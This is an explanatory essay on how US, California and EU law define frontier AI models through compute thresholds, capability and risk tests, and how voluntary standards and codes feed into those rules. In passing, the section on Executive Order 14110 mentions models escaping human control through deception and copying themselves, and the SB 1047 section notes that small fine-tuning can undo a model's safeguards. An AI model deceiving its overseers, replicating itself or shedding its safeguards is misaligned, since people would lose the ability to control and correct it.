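# Defining frontier AI models in law, and how voluntary standards use the definition

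## What a legal definition and a voluntary standard each do

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program and solve problems across many subjects, whereas older systems did one job. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for these models, and each rule has to define which models it covers. Guidance on what developers should do in practice often comes instead from voluntary standards, which are commitments, codes and technical documents that no one is legally required to adopt. Lawyers call these soft law, as opposed to hard law, which authorities and courts can enforce.

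The word "frontier" does not by itself define which models it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3. Fourteen months later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven, and no model appears on both lists. The companies also differ, with Alibaba and Tencent only on the earlier list and the French company Mistral only on the later one. Both lists rest on judgement, and a company could not use either to find out whether it had legal duties.

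### Why the law singles these models out

Developers of the newest models cannot readily predict all their uses before building them, and may not discover them immediately afterwards, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that many abilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for good or harm, and that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes the harms lawmakers have in mind as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

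Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is also expensive and requires specialists, and most AI products could not provide such help. Laws often use thresholds to deal with this sort of problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that American labour law exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping duties, and that the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely than smaller ones.

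A frontier rule therefore leaves out much on purpose. Sexton lists scams, deepfakes and discrimination, all of which are possible with older and weaker models. Sexton also lists agent platforms, the software that lets a model operate a computer. Other laws have to cover these.

### Vague lines and misplaced lines

If a statute used the term "frontier model" without defining it, some companies would do more than the law required out of caution, and others would do too little and be penalized. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the public would also face weaker protection, costlier enforcement and more lawsuits over which models the law covers.

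The same paper gives an example from energy law. An American statute defines "small electric motor", but not in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy took the term to mean motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and in 2011 upheld the department's reading, because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court has since abolished that duty, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Unless Congress has left the definition to the agency, a court today would choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute. A vague definition is therefore riskier in the United States than it used to be, and a developer might learn whether its model counted only years after training it.

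A precise threshold can still be set so low that it burdens harmless models or so high that it misses dangerous ones. It can also become outdated. American export controls of the 1990s and early 2000s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, sees the same problem developing in the European Union, with tens of models about to cross a threshold that dates from 2023.

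Heim and Koessler give reasons both for lowering and for raising a threshold based on computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But it might need to be raised if the models above it turn out to pose little danger, or if cheaper computing brings small firms over it.

It matters who can change the legal definition. A definition that a legislature writes into the statute has democratic authority and is hard to challenge in court, but it is slow to amend. An agency can move faster and usually knows the subject better, though an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. Many schemes put a general definition in the statute and have the agency keep a detailed one up to date.

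### The possible criteria, and when anyone can measure them

Legislators can choose from six main kinds of test. These differ in cost, accuracy, and what Bommasani and colleagues call determination time, which is when the result first becomes available. A duty that applies before then does not work well. For example, a developer that learns only after release that the duty applied to it cannot go back and handle its training data differently.

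The developer's size is the easiest criterion to establish, because revenue, spending and headcount exist before a training run begins. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a framework that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded 500 million dollars or its annual AI research budget exceeded 1 billion dollars. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would also vary its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues distrust ordinary measures of company size because a small firm can build a hugely influential model, as DeepSeek did, while an enormous company in another industry may only be trying AI out. Anthropic's framework addresses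 the problem of large companies in other industries by counting only AI revenue and research spending, but it doesn't address the problem of small firms with influential models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Developers estimate the figure before training, if only to set a budget, and can confirm it afterwards. A cloud provider can also check it from outside. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but compute is only loosely linked to danger. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which place it in the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The best-known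 American threshold, which dates from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, is 10^26 FLOP.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule or safeguard applies, such as a certain score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for finding software vulnerabilities. The test requires a trained model, so a capability threshold suits rules about release better than rules about training. Its great advantage is that it does not become outdated as training becomes more efficient, which is why Sexton would ideally have statutes use it. Agreeing on a test is difficult because a general-purpose model does so many things that good benchmarks for it are notoriously hard to build.

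Risk is even closer to what legislators care about, but it is even harder to measure. Executive Order 14110 included a risk-based definition alongside its compute threshold. The definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical weapons. Evaluators can begin to estimate risk after training, but they cannot finish then because risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, and some of that becomes visible only after release. Unlike a compute threshold, a risk test could in principle exempt a highly capable model that had proved safe.

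Legislators can also define a frontier model by how well people understand it. Chemicals law offers a precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and under the Toxic Substances Control Act anything not on the list is "new" and needs permission. Under this approach, a frontier model would be one that regulators do not yet know well, and it would leave the category once they did. Before training, a regulator can presume that a model far larger than any predecessor will be unfamiliar. Only testing after training, and probably use after release, can show that the model has become familiar. Someone would have to decide when that had happened, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

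Deployment context means who uses the model and for what. Under the AI Act, officials must consider, among other things, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Such figures generally exist only after release, and the developer of an open model, which others can download and run themselves, may never have them. User numbers alone are a weak measure of danger, but they help in assessing harms that grow with use.

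Most actual definitions mix these tests, and their breadth depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or just one. The AI Act widens the category by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. Anthropic's framework uses cumulative tests, which narrow the category, so it would exclude a very large model from a developer with little revenue and modest research spending.

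### Estimating training compute

Compute thresholds dominate the laws so far, so the arithmetic is worth following once. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, which yields a prediction and costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters and costs about four. That makes six:

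C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published both inputs for the company's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure for pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, is also 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than two fifths of the American one, so the model counts as a regulated frontier model under the first but not the second.

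The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so P must count only those active parameters. The choice of count can decide whether a law applies. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24, far below the European threshold. Mistakenly using all 400 billion would give about 4.1 × 10^25, well above it.

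A second method calculates compute from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they reach on average. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Peak speed and total compute are easy to confuse because people write "FLOPS" for both, but a threshold for models applies to total compute.

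The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, that allows a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which leaves the model on the same side of both thresholds. The bigger uncertainty is what to count. The Commission counts the cumulative total, including later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even discarded samples. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns from. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, and that re-measuring after every adjustment is impractical. Their argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since put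 much more computation into the later stages of training. As they continue to do so, the legal status of a model near a threshold will depend more on which computation is counted.

### Which models, and what their developers must do

A definition determines only which models a rule covers. What their developers must do is a separate question, and debates about thresholds often confuse the two. Someone who objects that compute is a poor measure of danger may be objecting to using it as a filter, or to using it to decide which safeguards a model needs. The second objection is much stronger, and Heim and Koessler accept it even though they defend compute thresholds. In their scheme, crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer study, and the results of that study, including tests against capability thresholds, should determine the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues are more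 skeptical of compute but reach a similar position. They write that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen.

A legal definition determines which models a law covers. Voluntary standards mostly help specify developers' duties, which statutes tend to state in terms too general for an engineer to work from, such as "assess and mitigate systemic risks". In Europe, a developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold may still sign the commitments written for models above it, as the European Commission confirms. Signing does not change the model's legal category.

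### Commitments, codes and technical standards

Voluntary standards come in several kinds, and the main difference between them is who controls the text.

A company commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct, made alone or with competitors. The usual example is a safety framework, a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The developer writes and interprets the framework, can revise it, and can choose how to define the models it covers.

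Companies, officials and outside experts draft a code of practice together, and each company then decides whether to sign it. If the code is written to add detail to a statute, it uses the statute's definition. The companies can influence the code's wording but cannot change it later on their own.

Recognised standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), develop technical standards through a set procedure of drafts, comments and votes. The procedure is slow, but it keeps any single developer from controlling the result, which makes legislators more willing to give the standard legal weight. Many technical standards do not distinguish frontier models from others, because any organisation may adopt them, so a statute that relies on such a standard has to make the distinction itself.

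### How the law can use a voluntary standard

The lightest method is to require a developer to state publicly which standards it follows and how, without requiring it to follow any. The standard remains voluntary, but a false statement about it can become a legal offence. This method also has a constitutional advantage in the United States. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and a list of the standards a company follows comes closer to that than a discussion of its product's dangers. The method's weakness is that a developer can comply by disclosing that it does very little.

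A presumption of conformity rewards a developer for following a standard by treating it as compliant with the legal duties that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. In the European Union, this effect belongs to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission describes a code of practice as a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist, and says that signing an approved code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance but creates no presumption of conformity. Standards and codes are both optional, and the Commission's *General FAQ* mentions "alternative adequate means" for developers that would rather demonstrate compliance another way. A presumption needs a precise legal definition, because it is of little value to a developer that is unsure whether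 the duties apply to it.

Incorporation by reference goes further, because the statute or regulation names a technical standard and makes it compulsory for those the law covers. The standard's text becomes part of the law without being copied into it. American federal regulations normally incorporate one particular edition. When the standards body publishes a better one, the old edition stays binding until the agency amends its rule, which is awkward in a field where testing methods change every few months. A reference to "the current edition" would avoid the delay, but would let a private body change the law.

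A safe harbour from liability protects a company against lawsuits by injured people, whereas a presumption of conformity concerns its dealings with the regulator. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, a business has a defence against certain claims over data breaches if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This protection is valuable to companies, so the quality of the standard matters most here, because under a weak standard injured people lose their claims and get little safety in return.

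Courts can also use voluntary standards when no statute requires it. Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice and the defendant's own promises are evidence on that question, though they do not decide it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners at the time did not supply them. By that reasoning, an AI developer could keep every commitment its industry had made and still be found negligent, and the court would not need a definition of "frontier model" to find it so.

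## Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047: the origin of the 10^26 threshold

A government that wants developers to report before an accident has to tell them who must report, though a court can judge negligence afterwards without defining "frontier model". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 described dangerous abilities in words and set a threshold of 10^26 operations, to be used until the Department of Commerce settled on a better definition. The department never did, but the threshold remained in use after the order ended.

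### The two definitions in the order

The order's broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model" has five parts, and a model must meet all of them (Federal Register, 2023). It must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of raw material instead of learning from examples that people have labelled. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

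A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The words "easily modified" also covered models that would become dangerous only after someone else had adjusted them. Both choices make sense if the worry is that thieves might copy a model or that its developer might publish it. But the definition did not specify how well a model had to perform to reach a "high level" of performance.

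Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Because integer operations counted, developers could not avoid the duties by training with whole-number arithmetic.

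Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines in one data centre had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at peak speed, and about 23 days at half that speed.

The broad definition and the interim compute threshold do not cover the same models. A protein model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations would cross the interim threshold but might well be too small and specialised for the broad definition. A general-purpose model with dangerous abilities, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would meet the broad definition, but its developer would not have to report it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the interim compute threshold alone determined whether a general-purpose model had to be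 reported.

### Why the threshold lay above every existing model

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that the aim was at least partly to cover models that went beyond existing ones, since the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The reporting duties fit this reading, because they applied to companies that were developing such models or showed an intention to do so. With a threshold just above the compute used for existing models, the government would learn about the next generation while companies were still planning it.

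*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that California legislators received from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that June, put the computation used to train the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. This overstated the gap, since Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the threshold, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released the following month. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, less than sixteen months after Biden signed the order.

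The Center for Data Innovation also objects that definitions built on this figure have no strong technical basis. That seems right if the threshold is meant to mark where models become dangerous, because nobody had shown that this happens at 10^26 operations rather than at half or twice as many. A threshold for notification needs less support, since it only has to lie somewhat beyond what people already know. But it has to be updated as that knowledge grows, and the order left that task to Commerce.

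### Reports based on voluntary guidance, and the end of the order

The order imposed the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a law about American industry's capacity to supply the national defence. A covered company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, "based on guidance developed by NIST".

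NIST's guidance was generally voluntary, but companies above the threshold had to file reports based on it. The order set no pass mark. The reporting requirements were due within 90 days, while the guidance was due within 270. Until the guidance was issued, companies had to report any tests they had run on subjects listed in the order, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

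Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS first sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any activity they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, and BIS would then have sent them questions. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the proposal kept the order's broad definition and the 10^26 figure. BIS changed only the network speed threshold for clusters, raising it from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

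The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. This also ended the interim threshold, a month before the release of the first model that would have crossed it.

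### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

By then California had tried to put the same number into a statute. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The bill went much further than the order. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

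The text that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Without the date, the comparison would have become more demanding over time, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be better than one trained with as many in 2024. The bill used expected performance because its duties began before training, when no test results exist. A developer near the threshold would have had to forecast its model's scores to find out whether the law applied.

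Industry groups worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance test would gradually cover smaller developers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* recounts that in June Wiener deleted the performance test and added a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. He argued that this would leave startups "free to innovate without any new burdens". Supporters of regulation replied that the change weakened the bill and would cause it to become outdated.

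The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), measured cost by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower cost than one that rented them. The new cost condition would have started to exclude models only later, because in 2024 any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than 100 million dollars anyway.

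Suppose a developer builds a model in 2024 with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $120 million. Some years later, when computation costs a third as much, a second company builds an equally capable model. Later still, a third company builds another, using better training methods that need only a quarter of the operations.

| The same ability, built | Operations | Cost | May 2024 text | Final text |
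|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 2024 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | covered | covered |
| with cheaper computation | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 million | covered, by compute | not covered |
| with better methods as well | 3 × 10^25 | $10 million | covered, by performance | not covered |

Under the May text, a model had to meet only one of the two tests, so the category would have grown as training became cheaper, eventually including models that were ordinary for their time. The final text required a model to meet both tests, so the same fall in costs would have excluded newer models that could do everything their covered predecessors could.

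Which error is worse depends on whether danger comes from a model's capabilities or from its lead over other models. If the 2024 model could help someone make a biological weapon, the 10-million-dollar version can too, and more people can afford to build it, which favours the May text. The Assembly committee pointed out, however, that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and that in five years testing them rigorously might make no sense when others were using a hundred or a thousand times as much computation.

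The committee wanted a state agency to settle this as evidence came in. Under the final text, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027. It could not have changed the cost condition, which was set at 100 million dollars and would have risen every year with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the law would not have covered the third model in the table, because that model cost only 10 million dollars. The committee acknowledged that if models above 10^26 became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature might have to amend the law.

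### Fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they adjust it with further training. SB 1047 had to define when the result became a new covered model and the responsibility of whoever had fine-tuned it. A June 2024 version set the threshold at 25 per cent of the computation used to train the original model. Later versions used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final text also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than 10 million dollars.

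The Assembly committee doubted that computation was a sensible measure here. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less text. A small adjustment could therefore undo a model's safeguards while the original developer remained responsible for the model, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

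The bill's final wording may have left a gap. It made the original developer answerable for "derivatives", including copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but it applied the $10 million condition to these copies as well. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court might have rejected this reading because it conflicted with the bill's purpose.

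### How SB 1047 used voluntary standards

The bill's treatment of voluntary standards also changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March version, shows that developers who could not rule out hazardous capabilities in advance would have had to implement all "covered guidance". This included NIST guidance, applicable standards from standards bodies, and the safety practices of developers with comparable models. One company's voluntary precaution might therefore have become a legal duty for its competitors, and no one kept a list of such precautions.

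The final text of SB 1047 only required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other reputable standards organisations. But if California's Attorney General had sued a developer for failing to take reasonable care, the court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, though the comparison would not have been conclusive. The state's rules for auditors also had to be at least consistent with NIST's guidance, so a change to that voluntary guidance could have obliged California to change its binding rules.

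The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. While the bill was pending, Foley's *California Dreamin* (2024) had suggested that it could be a model for other legislatures even if it failed in California.

### Who may fix and update a definition

Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department choose any technical conditions, including tests of capability, while SB 1047 let California's agency change only the numbers in a formula that the legislature had fixed. Someone drafting a federal statute would also have to choose between these approaches, and American administrative law makes both risky.

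The first difficulty is that rulemaking is slow. After publishing a proposal and answering the public's comments, a federal agency must normally wait 30 to 60 days before its final rule takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agency estimates that the whole process takes an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Small changes to a definition may go faster. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds several months. BIS took more than ten months after the order just to publish its proposal.

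An agency can move faster by skipping some or all of these steps for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. A 1992 federal appeals court case involved an agency that had for decades used this exception to set weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the market and the weather a month ahead. Congress can also set deadlines, or let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. A federal version of SB 1047's annual update would probably need a provision of this kind.

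A court may also reject the agency's definition. In the dispute over small electric motors, the statute told the Department of Energy to prescribe tests and efficiency standards for the motors but did not expressly tell it to define them. After *Loper Bright*, the department could still argue that Congress implicitly left the definition to it, but that argument would be weaker than the one that won in 2011. A statute that expressly told Commerce to write the definition, as the order did, would probably avoid this problem.

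A federal statute that used SB 1047's performance test from May 2024 would be more open to legal challenge. If an agency announced in 2028 that 2 × 10^25 operations now achieved the performance that 10^26 had achieved in 2024, a developer that had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations could challenge the conversion in court with a fair chance of success, unless Congress had expressly authorised the agency to make it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that even express permission to update a compute threshold might not allow the agency to switch to a different measure if compute stopped being a useful one.

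Congress could respond by giving an agency very broad authority, but two constitutional doctrines discourage that. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. At present, a statute needs only to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The Court may become stricter, however. In a dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details. Under that approach, a statute that only told an agency to decide what "frontier model" meant might be unconstitutional.

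The major questions doctrine is the more immediate problem. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets BIS set the technical conditions for frontier models. In the example, BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a highly capable kind of AI that needs little computation. If BIS then adds a capability test, a court could hold that Congress had not clearly authorised so large an extension.

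Congress would probably be safest naming the criteria an agency may use, including capability tests, and expressly letting the agency switch between them. It has delegated definitions before. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Congress has also let private standards bodies keep definitions current. The statutory definition of "drug" refers to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work, and federal toy safety rules have to follow revisions of an industry standard. Congress could give a technical standard for frontier models the same role, in which case a voluntary document would determine who had legal duties. In a similar proposal, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center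 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing and standards office within NIST, to write and regularly update a capability-based definition in consultation with industry.

### Where the number went next

Legislators have so far chosen to copy the 10^26 figure. SB 1047 also used the order's description of a computing cluster, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the bill reached Newsom on 9 September 2024. On the same day, according to Inside Government Contracts, BIS proposed raising that speed to 300 gigabits per second. If Newsom had signed the bill and BIS had completed its rule, federal and state law would have defined a large cluster differently.

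Lawmakers kept using the main threshold, 10^26, after the veto of SB 1047 and the revocation of Biden's order. The order had supplied the number for use until Commerce replaced it, but it is now in the statutes of three states. California used it again in SB 53, the narrower law that it passed in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also uses it. New York's law at first included a $100 million cost condition like the one in SB 1047, but amendments in March 2026 removed it. The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower and lets developers argue that a model above it does not belong in the category.

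## The EU AI Act: a rebuttable presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP that works as a rebuttable presumption. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to be one of the most advanced unless its developer shows that it is not. Under the Executive Order's interim threshold, a developer could have disputed the compute figure but not the classification based on it.

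The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

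### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, and the European Commission concluded that no list of tasks could replace one. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) therefore offer an "indicative criterion", under which a model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate either language (text, code or speech) or images or video from text.

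The figure comes from a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general enough to count. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of about that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was above 10^23 because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, was below, although the recital suggests that it should count. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22. It raised the figure after dropping several example models that academic groups and non-profits had built purely for research, which it did not think should be in scope.

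The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it, but the Commission would not call that model general-purpose because it does one job. A model below 10^23 can qualify if it is unusually versatile. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that "significant generality" remains undefined, so companies with models near the threshold still have to study what those models can do. The vagueness is probably deliberate, and it hardly matters for the most capable models, which are far above 10^23 and plainly general.

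A company can also place a model on the market without selling it. The Commission counts internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU when it supplies the model to another company. If the second company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, the second company becomes the provider instead.

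### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

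The Commission confirms that this definition does not refer to a fixed level of ability, and expects the level to change as models improve. Unlike SB 1047's performance test, which was tied to models trained "in 2024", the European category should continue to cover only the leading models of the day. A model that would have been among the most advanced in 2024 might not qualify in 2027, even if it could do just as much harm.

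The Act provides for measuring these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the Commission is to specify later. Until then, classification depends mainly on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

A developer could therefore face systemic-risk duties without having to notify anyone. Suppose it trains a model very efficiently with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model matches the best in the world. On the wording of Article 51, the model belongs in the systemic-risk category from that moment. But the Commission says in its guidelines that, until it specifies other indicators, a developer has to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a large modification to a model already in the category. The developer also has no official test for whether its model qualifies.

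Designation can fill this gap. The Commission may start the process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which officials may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously it can work;
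- its reach, measured by registered business users in the EU and by registered end users.

Reach differs from the other criteria because an ordinary model can have an enormous number of users. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed giving it more weight. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports the study's own reservations that more providers would come under regulation and that regulators would need expertise in monitoring bias and misinformation. The change would also extend a category for the most advanced models to include the most popular ones.

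A designated provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If refused, it may ask again after another six months. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold and failed to notify it. The duties then apply from the date of the crossing, and the provider risks a fine.

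### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually know before they reach the threshold, because they have to reserve computing capacity long before a large training run ends. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then.

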